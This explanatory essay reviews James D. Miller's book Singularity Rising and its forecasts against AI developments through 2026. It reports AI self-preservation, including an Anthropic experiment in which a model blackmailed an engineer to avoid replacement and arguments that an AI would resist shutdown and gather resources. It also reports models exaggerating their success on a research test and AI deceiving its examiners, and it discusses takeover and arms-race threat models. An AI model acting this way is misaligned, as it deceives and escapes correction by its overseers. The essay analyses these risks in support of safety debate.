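# James D. Miller's Singularity Rising (2012): its forecast, its arguments and how they have aged

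## The book and its forecast of a singularity

*Singularity Rising*, by James D. Miller, is about a future in which machines, or people with enhanced minds, become far more intelligent than any human has ever been. Miller is an economist, and much of the book concerns how such a future would affect jobs, investments and families. BenBella Books published it in October 2012, seven years after the inventor Ray Kurzweil's bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* brought the idea to a wide audience. The publisher marketed Miller's book to "the average person" as a source of career and investment advice for the years before such a future arrives.

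Miller's CV lists a law degree from Stanford (1992), a doctorate in economics from the University of Chicago (1997) and a post at Smith College since 1996. The college's faculty page gives Miller's specialties as law and economics, game theory and the economics of future technology. Miller spoke at the 2008 Singularity Summit and by 2013 had become a research adviser to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of very capable AI. The introduction to Luke Muehlhauser's interview *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies* (MIRI, 2013) adds that Miller belongs to Alcor, a cryonics provider that preserves its members' bodies after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Miller therefore had a personal as well as a professional interest in the future.

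### From faster computers to greater intelligence

The Singularity is a period in which greater-than-human intelligence changes civilization so much that ordinary forecasting fails. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (2013), a reprint of a 1993 essay, emphasized the cause, predicting that technology would soon create "entities with greater-than-human intelligence". Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) put more weight on speed, and defined the Singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In Miller's version, the greater intelligence could be in machines, improved humans, or both.

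The forecast begins with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. BenBella's description of the book calls the growth of human and machine intelligence an "almost inevitable outcome" of this law. A doubling every two years from 2012 to 2045, the year Kurzweil chose for the Singularity, would multiply computing power by roughly 90,000.

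Faster chips alone do not produce greater intelligence, so Miller considers several ways it might arise. Programmers might build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work a human can, and the AGI might then rewrite its own code to become smarter. Engineers might instead produce a brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular human brain that thinks and works as the original would. People might merge with their machines, or genetic selection and drugs might raise human intelligence directly, with little help from AI.

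Miller concludes that at least one of these routes will succeed. Vinge had already treated the number of routes as a reason for confidence. As an illustration, with numbers that are not Miller's, suppose there are four independent routes, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance that all four fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance that at least one works. But the routes are not independent, so having several of them is less reassuring than this calculation suggests. Self-improving AI, emulation and the merger of people with machines all need abundant cheap computing, and if that stopped growing they would probably fail together. The total would then fall back toward the 30% for biological enhancement alone.

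The publisher's description lists five scenarios:

- People merge with machines, and society becomes fantastically wealthy and nearly immortal.
- Billions of cheap AIs push human wages almost to nothing while investors grow rich.
- Businesses change their investment plans because they expect a period of intense creative destruction.
- Inequality falls around the world as technology offsets the damage that poor surroundings do to people's minds.
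- Drugs for Alzheimer's disease, or for keeping soldiers alert, turn out to raise everyone's IQ and speed up economic growth.

The "billions of cheap AIs" are most likely brain emulations. Robin Hanson, an economist who has written at length about emulations and whose ideas fill much of the book's thirteenth chapter, reviewed an advance copy in 2012. In his review, *Miller's Singularity Rising*, he noted that Miller discusses emulations only as a large population in a working economy, and other kinds of AI only as a single machine that outgrows everyone. He found no discussion of an economy full of ordinary AIs and no explanation for leaving it out. That gap looks awkward in 2026, when companies run AI models in very large numbers and sell their work by the task.

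### Reception

Most of the early attention came from people who already took the subject seriously. Miller's distributor prints endorsements from Vinge, the investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded the Singularity Summit, and Muehlhauser, who then headed the organization Miller would soon advise. Nikola Danaylov (2013), in *James D. Miller on Singularity Rising*, thought the book's future was richer, more balanced and in some ways more utopian than Hanson's.

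Peter Rothman's *Editor's Blog Review*, in the transhumanist magazine *H+*, recommended the book as a clear and concise introduction that anyone with a high-school education could follow, including the game theory. Rothman would recommend Miller to many newcomers before Kurzweil. Readers who knew the work of MIRI and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist whose followers gathered on the website LessWrong, would find no surprises in it. Hanson had a similar impression that Miller usually writes as a tutor explaining other people's positions and adds a few original economic arguments. He also doubted that the book would sell widely. The forecast is therefore best read as a careful popular statement of what one intellectual circle believed around 2012.

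### What the book commits to on dates

According to Hanson's review, Miller never says which route to a singularity is most likely or when one will arrive. Yet Miller is confident that one will arrive eventually, calls Kurzweil's date of 2045 "robust", and gives readers personal advice as if it will come within their lifetimes.

A forecast in this form is very hard to mark right or wrong. A prediction that something will happen "eventually" can't be proved wrong, because there is always more time. Advice for the reader's lifetime implies a deadline, but a loose one, since someone who was 25 in 2012 could reasonably expect to live into the 2060s. BenBella's description mentions "the next forty years", which points to about 2052, but the publisher was describing how enhanced intelligence will shape civilization, not predicting when a machine will match a person. Scoring a forecaster properly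 requires a recognizable event, a date and a probability. By Hanson's account, the book describes a vivid event but takes its date from others.

The borrowed date, 2045, belongs to the second of two milestones in the publisher's summary of Kurzweil's later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In the first, AI exceeds human intelligence by the end of the 2020s. In the second, people connect their brains directly to AI by 2045 and become a million times more intelligent. Only the second is the Singularity, so anyone who cites today's AI as proof that 2045 was "robust" is testing the earlier and easier milestone.

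Miller gave a more specific forecast later in an interview for *Unsupervised Learning*, a podcast by the geneticist and writer Razib Khan. Khan (2024) released the episode to the public on February 23, 2024. According to Khan's summary in *James Miller: the end of world as we know it*, Miller was "very bullish" on Kurzweil's prediction that AI would overtake humans by 2030, and expected nearly godlike AI to make humans obsolete around 2050. Miller thought the book's material on computing had held up well but was disappointed by the slow progress in human biology.

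These dates can be checked, but they deserve less credit as foresight than they would have in 2012, because Miller gave them more than a year after ChatGPT's release, when a great many people had moved their forecasts earlier. They also fit poorly with the book's description of an AI that goes from human level to vastly superhuman in weeks or less, which makes the gap between 2030 and 2050 hard to explain. Miller may have come to expect slower progress, or the two dates may be loose estimates not meant to be compared; Khan's summary doesn't make clear which.

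By January 2026 Miller was writing as though the forecast had started to come true. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay he wrote with extensive help from AI, claims that we have left speculative fiction behind and "begun to build the very agents that constitute the risk".

### The forecast against the AI of late 2026

The part of the forecast about machine intelligence looks far stronger now than it did in 2012, since AI systems have solved two problems that human experts had failed to solve. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic puzzles. Researchers had built a large body of theory on it. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a proof that a computer had checked line by line. On December 4 another OpenAI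 model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

Neither result shows that AGI has arrived, since the definition requires the full range of human intellectual work and mathematics is an unusually well-defined part of it. Ordinary office work is a better test of range. The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work and published the results on November 17, 2026, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capability.

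Jason Furman, who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, has a more favorable view. The council has about 35 people and supplies the president with economic analysis. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimated on November 1 that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did in those years. A milder remark in October, that Furman would reluctantly choose today's AI systems over 20 of the council's staff, had already drawn a mostly negative reaction, including from many friends and former colleagues. The ten-person estimate is one expert's, and it covers only reproducing past work. Furman treated what the council should do next as a separate and more important question. The estimate is compatible with Epoch's test, because ten experienced economists can assign the work, catch the errors and decide what is worth asking, while an AI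 being tested as an employee has to do much of that alone.

AI systems in 2026 surpass the best humans at some of the hardest intellectual work but still fall short of a competent employee at some more ordinary tasks. Miller's date for human-level AI, about 2030, is a little over three years away. His forecast is reasonable, though few economists would have said so in 2012. All of this progress came from machine AI, so it doesn't support brain emulation or enhanced humans as routes to a singularity, but the forecast only needed one route to work.

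It is much less clear whether the change will remake civilization. The economist John Quiggin (2026) describes two possible futures in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, posted on November 29. In one, superintelligent agents become real and AI grows until it takes over the economy. In the other, AI transforms a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, but has little effect on many others. Quiggin finds the second slightly more plausible at the moment but adds that no one can tell for sure.

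The reasoning depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how much more of it people buy when the price drops. If the elasticity is 1, halving the price doubles the quantity bought, so total spending stays the same. If it is above 1, each price cut raises computing's share of the economy, and if it is below 1, each cut lowers that share. Quiggin argues that the figure has stayed so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy has barely moved, despite enormous growth in computing power. This is a good objection to any argument that infers a transformed society directly from Moore's law. It has less force against Miller's full argument, because a machine that could replace a worker outright would compete for the whole wage bill, and past demand for computers is little guide to the size of that market. Quiggin does allow for this in the first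 scenario. But Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, a post from October, still compares superhuman AI to fusion power, as something always 20 years away.

### Was it the hardware?

Computing power kept growing, and faster than Moore's law would suggest. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the AI computing capacity added each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. This is a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, down from roughly six times in 2023.

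However, the comparison makes the old argument look stronger than it is. Moore's law describes better chips, while Epoch's figure counts all the new chips that the world installs, so it also rises when companies simply spend more. A November item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* separates the two effects for one supplier. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom doubled the computing power of the AI chips it shipped. The number of chips rose by about 65%, so the average chip improved by only about 21%. One company's quarter proves little about the long run, but it shows that computing capacity can grow rapidly mainly because companies buy more chips, and that kind of growth can slow when money runs short.

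Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, concluded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for getting results out of a given amount of computation, has contributed more than hardware to the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and some of those models advanced the frontier. Epoch AI estimated that an earlier model, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, at least five times as much.

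Kaplan's account conflicts in part with Epoch's finding that the computation used for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Kaplan is better placed to know about Claude, because Epoch estimates many of its figures from outside, and he says that public estimates of Anthropic's computation have typically been too high. Epoch's price data also suggest a large role for algorithms. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen at least ninefold a year, and a doubling of chip performance every two years would account for a factor of only 1.4 a year. Thinner profit margins may explain some of the remainder, but hardly most of it.

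Hardware still matters. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to discover and test better algorithms. But progress also depends on new ideas, which weakens the method by which Kurzweil arrived at a date and Miller came to trust it. Hardware improves on a schedule that an outsider can plot, while ideas arrive less regularly. In Khan's summary of the 2024 interview, the invention of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was a jump, and the curve that runs through it to human-level AI in 2030 is a smoothed one.

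## The intelligence explosion and the danger of unfriendly AI

Progress in AI may depend on new ideas as well as faster chips, and so far people have found most of those ideas. An intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in an AI's ability as it repeatedly improves itself, would begin once an AI became better than its makers at finding such ideas. Miller and Yudkowsky also call a fast intelligence explosion a "foom".

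### The self-improvement loop

In the 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, Miller quoted the book's account of an intelligence explosion. An AI of human-level intelligence reads its own source code and looks for a way to make itself smarter. When it finds one, it makes a copy of itself with the change and tests the copy. If the copy is smarter, it replaces the original. The new AI can then find improvements that the old one missed, and the process repeats.

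This description doesn't guarantee that the loop speeds up. Each new AI is a better researcher, but its predecessors have already used the easiest ideas. As an illustration, suppose the first improvement takes a month. If extra intelligence outweighs the growing difficulty, so that each round goes 10% faster than the last, 25 rounds take about ten months and the 25th takes three days. If the growing difficulty outweighs the extra intelligence, so that each round takes 10% longer, the same 25 rounds take more than eight years and the 25th takes nearly ten months. A fairly small difference in how much extra intelligence helps research therefore separates an explosion from a slowdown.

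AI research contains both shallow and deep improvements. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which human researchers cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October 2024. They used Muon, a new training method that came out of original mathematical work. The essay also describes an AI system that beat the best human code for one step of the protein-modelling program AlphaFold by more than 15%. Experts found its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better", but an AI that only executes known ideas better will eventually run out of them.

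The loop also needs a quick and accurate test of whether the copy is smarter. If the test is poor, the AI will keep copies that merely pass it well. Miller told Muehlhauser that an AI whose intelligence rests on "easily alterable and testable computer code" would likely foom above some threshold. Modern models fit that description badly. Their abilities lie in billions of numbers set during training. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, Miller (2023) describes these with Yudkowsky's phrase "giant inscrutable matrices". An AI can rewrite a training program in minutes, but testing the change means training another model, which takes time and a lot of computing power.

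### Weeks, days or hours

Miller expects that within weeks, days or even hours, the loop will turn a human-level AI into an "ultra-AI", his term for an AI far more intelligent than any human. Hanson found three arguments in the book for this timescale.

Nanotechnology factories that build copies of themselves out of molecules might double in number every hour, so a single factory could become almost 17 million in a day. This would give an AI physical power very quickly, but only after someone had designed a working factory, and the doubling time is no guide to how long that would take. Miller argued in 2023 that a superintelligence could probably develop such machines fast, since living cells prove that they are possible. He also accepted that real-world experiments take time and might be the main bottleneck. His proposed test was whether AI could produce breakthroughs of practical, commercial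 and military value outside software. The recent results in mathematics don't count toward it, because proofs don't require laboratory experiments.

Another argument is that, on a scale of all possible minds, a chimpanzee isn't far from John von Neumann, the mathematician whom Miller uses as his standard of genius. The gap between an ordinary person and a genius seems large because we rarely compare people with anything else. If the gap is small, an AI that reaches the bottom of the human range might soon pass the top.

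METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks that an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) gives about 30 seconds for the best model of 2022, 4 minutes for 2023, 40 minutes for 2024, 6 hours for 2025 and 12 hours for early 2026. That is a 1,440-fold increase, or a doubling every four or five months. Miller was right that machines could cross a large part of the human range quickly, but it has taken them years. These gains only partly test the book's claim, since people did most of the research behind them. A sudden acceleration might also be hard to spot, because METR's staff report that the abilities relevant to AI research and development are becoming harder to measure even as they improve rapidly (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving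 rapidly*).

The remaining argument is that evolution has trouble making several changes at once, whereas an AI could redesign many parts of a mind together and use materials that no animal can grow. This is a good reason to think that minds far better than ours are possible, but we can't infer from it how soon one would appear. Aircraft outfly birds for much the same reason, but engineers took more than 30 years to get from the first powered flight to the first jet.

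### One AI against the rest of the world

Hanson could not see how these arguments would let one AI overtake everyone else within weeks. Miller explains this doubt in the book (pp. 215–216) with the example of a James Bond villain who builds secret weapons on a private island. A few henchmen could not out-invent the world's weapons developers, even with an evil genius in charge. Miller grants that an AI slightly more intelligent than von Neumann would have no hope of beating humanity by the necessary margin. The two economists disagree about whether an AI could go from slightly smarter to vastly smarter before anyone caught up.

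Hanson and Yudkowsky had already debated the intelligence explosion online in 2008, and Miller contributed a guest post. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who led the team that invented the computer mouse. Engelbart planned to build computer tools that would help the team build better tools, a self-improvement loop that included people. The team demonstrated video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones.

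Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's feedback loop was weak by this measure, because a mouse doesn't make its inventor more intelligent. An AI that rewrote itself would have a much tighter loop. Yudkowsky explained why Engelbart is a poor precedent, but he didn't show that the tighter loop would be fast enough.

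Hanson later objected to Miller's economic work on similar grounds. Miller had assumed that one firm would develop the whole system at once and remake the world overnight, while Hanson expected an industry in which each firm makes a small part of the product and each innovation adds only a little. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Miller admitted that his analysis was worthless to anyone who gave a foom a low enough probability. He himself saw a significant chance of a foom unfolding within days, and said he thought so largely because of Yudkowsky.

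More importantly, Miller also conceded that an "outside view", which predicts from the record of similar cases, favors Hanson, because an intelligence explosion would be a sharp break with all past technology. Muehlhauser answered on Yudkowsky's behalf that there are several outside views, that the one based on the evolution of the human brain favors an explosion, and that they could be combined. If someone had 80% confidence in a view on which an explosion has a 1% chance, and 20% confidence in a view on which it has a 50% chance, the combined chance would be about 11%. That is high enough to worry about, but far too low to justify forecasting an explosion.

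By 2023 Miller had described a stronger rival to humanity than a single AI slightly smarter than von Neumann. He imagined a million copies of von Neumann, each running a million times faster than a human brain and free to rewrite its own code. In one week each copy would do about 19,000 years of thinking. This network might well defeat humanity, but it would need a trillion times the computing power of a single copy running at normal speed, and someone would have to own that hardware before the conflict began.

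Evidence from 2026 also supports Hanson's complaint that the book has only a single ultra-AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put six developers in the top group in March, with Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of one another on a chess-style rating scale based on people's votes on pairs of answers. A 25-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons. No developer was far ahead on this measure, though it could miss a large lead in research ability.

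### How much AI research AI can do

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This steep rise is the best evidence so far for Miller's side of the argument, though the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

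Even at face value, 26% is far from an intelligence explosion. If that share of the work took no time and the rest continued at the old speed, research would run about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic's August risk report fits this rough calculation. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quotes the company as saying that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. To fit two years of research into a week, AI would have to do about 99% of the work instantly.

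Code has grown much faster than research. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code as before in the second quarter of 2026, but the real productivity gain was unclear. One reason is that people still had to review the code, which The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes as the new bottleneck. A company could remove this bottleneck by letting AI review the code, but it would then know less about what it was building.

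Tests of original research are less favorable to the book. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked models to invent something as good as a recent human invention they had never seen, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both exaggerated their success. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

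This was a single invention, and the models might have done better with a different one. However, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies. AI agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers and did all the engineering without human help. The papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. The models of 2026 can do much of the labor in the book's loop, but they are still weak at finding improvements.

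### Why indifference would be enough

The danger would remain even if the loop were slow, because the book's argument about harm doesn't depend on speed. An unfriendly AI is a powerful AI whose goals leave no place for human welfare, whether or not it is hostile. Miller took the central argument from Yudkowsky. An AI can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal, however trivial. It can usually pursue that goal better with more energy and raw materials, and can't pursue it at all if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. Miller often repeats Yudkowsky's line that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else", and people also need some of the same resources to live.

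Page 28 of the book, which Miller cites in the 2023 essay, gives an odd example in which someone orders an AI to keep a cup on a table for a week. The cup is already almost certain to stay there, but the AI may take apart the solar system to cut the risk of failure from one in a billion to one in a trillion. The example shows that a modest task is no protection if the AI tries to make success as likely as possible. This danger is much smaller with an AI that stops once the odds are good enough, and engineers can at least try to build that kind.

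*But why would the AI kill us?*, a later post, addresses the objection that an indifferent AI has no particular reason to go out of its way to kill anyone. Miller's essay suggests that the AI would not have to go out of its way, because clean air, water and a stable climate might interfere with the machines.

Some experts doubt that an AI would seek power. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Miller that AI assistants won't want to take over unless people build that drive into them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought that AI might remain a tool, no more able to plot against us than a search engine. Miller replied that agents, which act on their own, would outcompete tools. Companies do now want to sell agents, as he predicted, but whether these agents will seek power depends on what they learn in training.

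There is some evidence that AI models can learn to preserve themselves. *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*, Miller's 2025 essay for the magazine *Aporia*, describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model access to a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that a newer model would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer to avoid being replaced. Because the scenario gave the model both a motive and the means for blackmail, the experiment doesn't show how often such behavior would occur in ordinary use. It shows that a model may try to preserve itself even without instructions to do so.

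### Racing, and striking first

Shulman (2011) explained why governments might not slow down even if the danger is this serious. A lead in AI could bring overwhelming military advantage, and states that feared falling behind could end up in an arms race.

Miller's version of the argument uses game theory, and the 2023 essay cites pages 47 to 53 of the book for the self-interest behind it. Each developer reasons that if superintelligence is unsafe, someone else will build it anyway, so holding back only delays extinction by a few months, and that if it is safe, holding back means giving up the rewards. This reasoning works only if the care developers take makes no difference to safety.

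If care does help, the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by hurrying but both end up worse off than if both had been careful. Suppose that a careful project has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a hurried one has a 30% chance. A state that hurries always wins the race against a careful one, and two states that make the same choice have an even chance of winning. Winning and surviving is worth 1, while losing and extinction are both worth 0. The table uses these numbers, which are not Miller's, to give the average payoff to one state.

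| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---:|---:|
| State is careful | 0.45 | 0 |
| State hurries | 0.70 | 0.35 |

Each state does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does, although both would prefer the 0.45 they get if both are careful to the 0.35 they get if both hurry. The temptation to hurry depends heavily on how bad it is to lose. If surviving in second place were worth more than about 0.56, neither state would gain by breaking an agreement to be careful. A treaty would then need only a way for each side to check on the other.

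Companies are under similar pressure. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that the first company to automate AI research could gain a decisive advantage, which gives all of them a reason to remove people from the process. Anthropic itself called in 2026 for a verifiable global mechanism that could slow or pause development.

The book also warns that the mere expectation of an intelligence explosion could start a war. A nuclear power that thought a hostile country was about to build an explosively self-improving AI might attack first, even at the risk of a third world war. This is the most original part of the book's case for danger, and it holds even if Hanson is right about speed, because leaders could start such a war over a mistaken belief about the AI.

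Miller returned to the idea in *Aporia*, writing that if AI will give absolute dominance to whoever controls it, a war over Taiwan, home to much of the world's advanced chip production, "suddenly becomes rational". He added that it could be more dangerous for leaders to think AI is safe than to think it is deadly, because if both sides expected the AI to kill its owners too, neither would gain from fighting over it.

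Security specialists now discuss the same problem. Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greater risk comes from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI. When several companies improve their models every few months, a nervous government has no obvious moment to strike, but also no clear sign that it can safely wait.

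### Miller's odds of survival

Miller put humanity's chance of survival at between 10% and 40% in the May 2023 essay. He was pessimistic partly because he had changed his mind about how people would handle powerful AI. As late as 2020 he had thought it plausible that they would be extremely cautious, but by 2023 he expected companies to release it as soon as it could make money.

Most of the remaining hope came from economics. In the book, Miller had already quoted Hanson's observation that we don't murder rich old people for their money (p. 148). Everyone who gains from markets has an interest in protecting property. Several superintelligent AIs might likewise spare humans and let them keep what they own, because each would fear a precedent for robbing the weak. People need only a tiny share of the universe's resources, so the AIs would give up little. Hanson had found such an economy of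 many AIs missing from the book.

Miller acknowledges a serious weakness in this argument, which is that the AIs could respect one another's property and still take ours. If they could read each other's code well enough to make binding promises, they could form an alliance that humans could not join. None of them would then worry that taking human property set a precedent for taking their own.

The estimate also includes the stranger possibility that aliens would save us. Miller gave a 10% chance that they are nearby, a 50% chance that they would stop a murderous AI, and a 50% chance that they would do so without wiping us out. Multiplied together, these give at least a 2.5% chance of survival. The calculation is correct, but there is almost no evidence for any of the three numbers, and the overall range of 10% to 40% is also a personal judgment.

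In the 2024 interview with Khan, Miller gave a 10% chance that Kurzweil was right about human immortality and a 90% chance that AI would push humanity aside as it consumed all available resources. These estimates don't measure the same thing as his earlier range, so they aren't clear evidence that he had moved to the bottom of it. People pushed aside by AI might still be alive, and some might survive without becoming immortal.

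The *Aporia* essay gives no percentage, but in it Miller writes that building an AI significantly smarter than us, without first learning to align it with our values, would probably lead to extinction or something worse. He compares AI to Cortés, whose technology could have strengthened the Aztec Empire if the Spanish had shared the Aztecs' values. The analogy is a little unfair to AI developers, because they have some influence over what their models value, while the Aztecs had none over what the Spanish valued.

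Miller's comparison with King Lear is better. Lear divided his kingdom among his daughters according to how well they professed their love, and the two who lied turned on him once they had power. A capable AI would likewise be able to predict what its examiners wanted to hear. We couldn't tell from even a perfect record under supervision how it would behave once nobody could overrule it, and we can't safely test that.

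## The economics of building AI and of expecting it

Miller's main contribution to the economics of AI is an argument that investors may fund projects that might kill them, even if they fully understand the danger. He set it out in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012), a chapter in the academic collection *Singularity Hypotheses*.

### Why investors might ignore catastrophe

As Miller explained to Muehlhauser, the model assumes that a company's attempt to build AGI ends in one of three ways. Under "Unsuccessful", the company fails and its investors lose money. Under "Riches", it succeeds and its investors become enormously wealthy. Under "Foom", it builds an AGI that quickly destroys the value of money. Foom includes human extinction, a utopia without scarcity, and a new order that ignores existing property rights.

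Miller compares Foom to a huge asteroid that might hit Earth. He argues that people should be willing to bet everything they own that it will miss, because their money would be useless if it hit. Investors can likewise ignore Foom, because no investment would pay off if it happened.

The table shows how this could distort a company's choices. The numbers are illustrative and are not Miller's.

| Outcome | Return on a stake of 1 | Chance under Plan A | Chance under Plan B |
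|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Riches | 8 | 10% | 10% |
| Unsuccessful | 0 | 90% | 30% |
| Foom | Worthless | 0% | 60% |

Suppose an ordinary investment returns 1. Plan A returns 0.10 × 8 = 0.8 on average, so investors refuse it. Plan B has the same chance of success, but most of its failures end in Foom. Money keeps its value in only 40% of cases, and in those cases the average return is (0.10 × 8) ÷ 0.40 = 2.0. Investors who refuse Plan A should therefore put money into Plan B, which Miller calls "evil". With these payoffs, any plan with the same chance of Riches and more than a 20% chance of Foom would attract them.

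The same arithmetic explains Miller's claim that a company might deliberately make its software incompatible with a "friendly AGI framework", a design meant to keep an AI's goals compatible with human welfare. A framework that made failure harmless would turn Plan B back into Plan A and drive investors away. One that only turned a deadly Foom into a happy one would add nothing to the share price. Miller accepted that a company might adopt a framework that also reduced its chance of ordinary failure.

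Economists have since put the central idea into a standard model of asset prices. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) shows that "doom" and "bliss" affect prices in the same way, because what people own stops mattering after either. We therefore can't tell from prices alone whether investors expect doom or bliss.

### The mithril mine

Muehlhauser raised the obvious objection that investors can stop a dangerous project by refusing to fund it, whereas a bettor's refusal has no effect on an asteroid. A sole funder of Plan B who wanted to live would certainly refuse to pay for it.

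Miller answered with the analogy of a mine that probably contains mithril, the precious metal of Tolkien's Middle-earth. Digging there might wake a Balrog, a monster that would destroy civilization. If you won't invest, the miners will get the money from someone else, perhaps people who don't believe in Balrogs. If you somehow close the mine, another group will eventually dig there, because mithril has military value. You face the danger whatever you do, so you might as well share the profits.

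A selfish investor's choice therefore depends on how much one refusal would reduce the danger. In the example, a stake in Plan B returns 0.8 on average if Foom counts as zero, while the ordinary investment returns 0.4. If the investor values survival at 10,000 times the stake, refusing makes sense only if it has at least a 1-in-15,000 chance of stopping the project. A small shareholder could easily have less influence than that, but a company's largest backer probably would not.

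In February 2017 Miller, who posts on LessWrong as James_Miller, extended the allegory to workers. A dwarf who turns down a mithril job for fear of the Balrog learns that the company will hire someone else. Even if he took a job in a gold mine instead, he would free another dwarf to dig for mithril. This argument is less convincing than the one about money, because investors' money is interchangeable but an exceptional AI researcher may be very hard to replace.

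If individual refusals achieve so little, preventing catastrophe is a public good. It benefits even people who contribute nothing, so private companies supply too little of it. Hanson lists this among the book's original arguments. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a numerical model to reach a similar conclusion, that society invests far too little in AI safety. The model's results are extremely sensitive to how much people dislike risk, but this finding held even under its more conservative assumptions.

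### Hanson's objections and the real AI companies

Hanson, in a comment printed with Miller's chapter, accepts the logic but not the premise that a single company would bring about an overnight change. The number of companies matters a great deal, because if AI comes from a whole industry, one company's reckless plan might add only 1% to the chance of Foom. The plan's return would rise from 0.80 to 0.81, and investors would still refuse. The speed of the change matters less. If the catastrophe came ten years after the profits, investors would have even less reason to hold back, because they could spend the money first.

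Hanson also thought a private company was more likely than a public one to attempt an ambitious AI project. Private companies made 54.5% of US business investment in 2007, and controlling shareholders managed 83.2% of them. Such an owner would care about losing everything in a Foom, whereas a share price reflects only the cases in which money survives. An owner with that much control also can't easily claim that their own refusal would make no difference.

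OpenAI and Anthropic both grew as private companies, as Hanson expected, and both tried to limit the power of ordinary investors. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on donations. In 2019 it created a company that could take investment and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their stake. OpenAI advised them to view the money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. This warning closely fits Miller's Foom scenario. In 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a company that can weigh a social mission against profit.

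Anthropic was such a corporation from early on, and it let a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company help choose its directors. It still needed billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, much as OpenAI had needed Microsoft's money. These backers were public companies large enough that refusing to invest would have mattered, so neither Miller's small investor nor Hanson's careful owner describes them well. Anthropic became more like the company in Miller's chapter when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, since few of its new shareholders could affect the danger by selling.

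The hope of ordinary profit is enough to explain why investors funded AI, so none of this shows that they did it because of Foom. Their worries have also been about ordinary losses, the outcome Miller calls Unsuccessful. Yardeni's *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (2026) describes a week in October when the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell below 80 cents on the dollar. The research firm Gartner had estimated that operators of AI data centers would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to earn healthy returns, but would get only $3.6 trillion.

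### Living as if the future will be very different

Plan B is better than other investments but worse than spending the money today. One unit spent now is worth 1 for certain, compared with 0.8 from Plan B and 0.4 from the ordinary investment. People would still save something, because each extra unit spent now brings less pleasure. But the prospect of Foom should reduce total saving while directing a larger share of it to AI companies.

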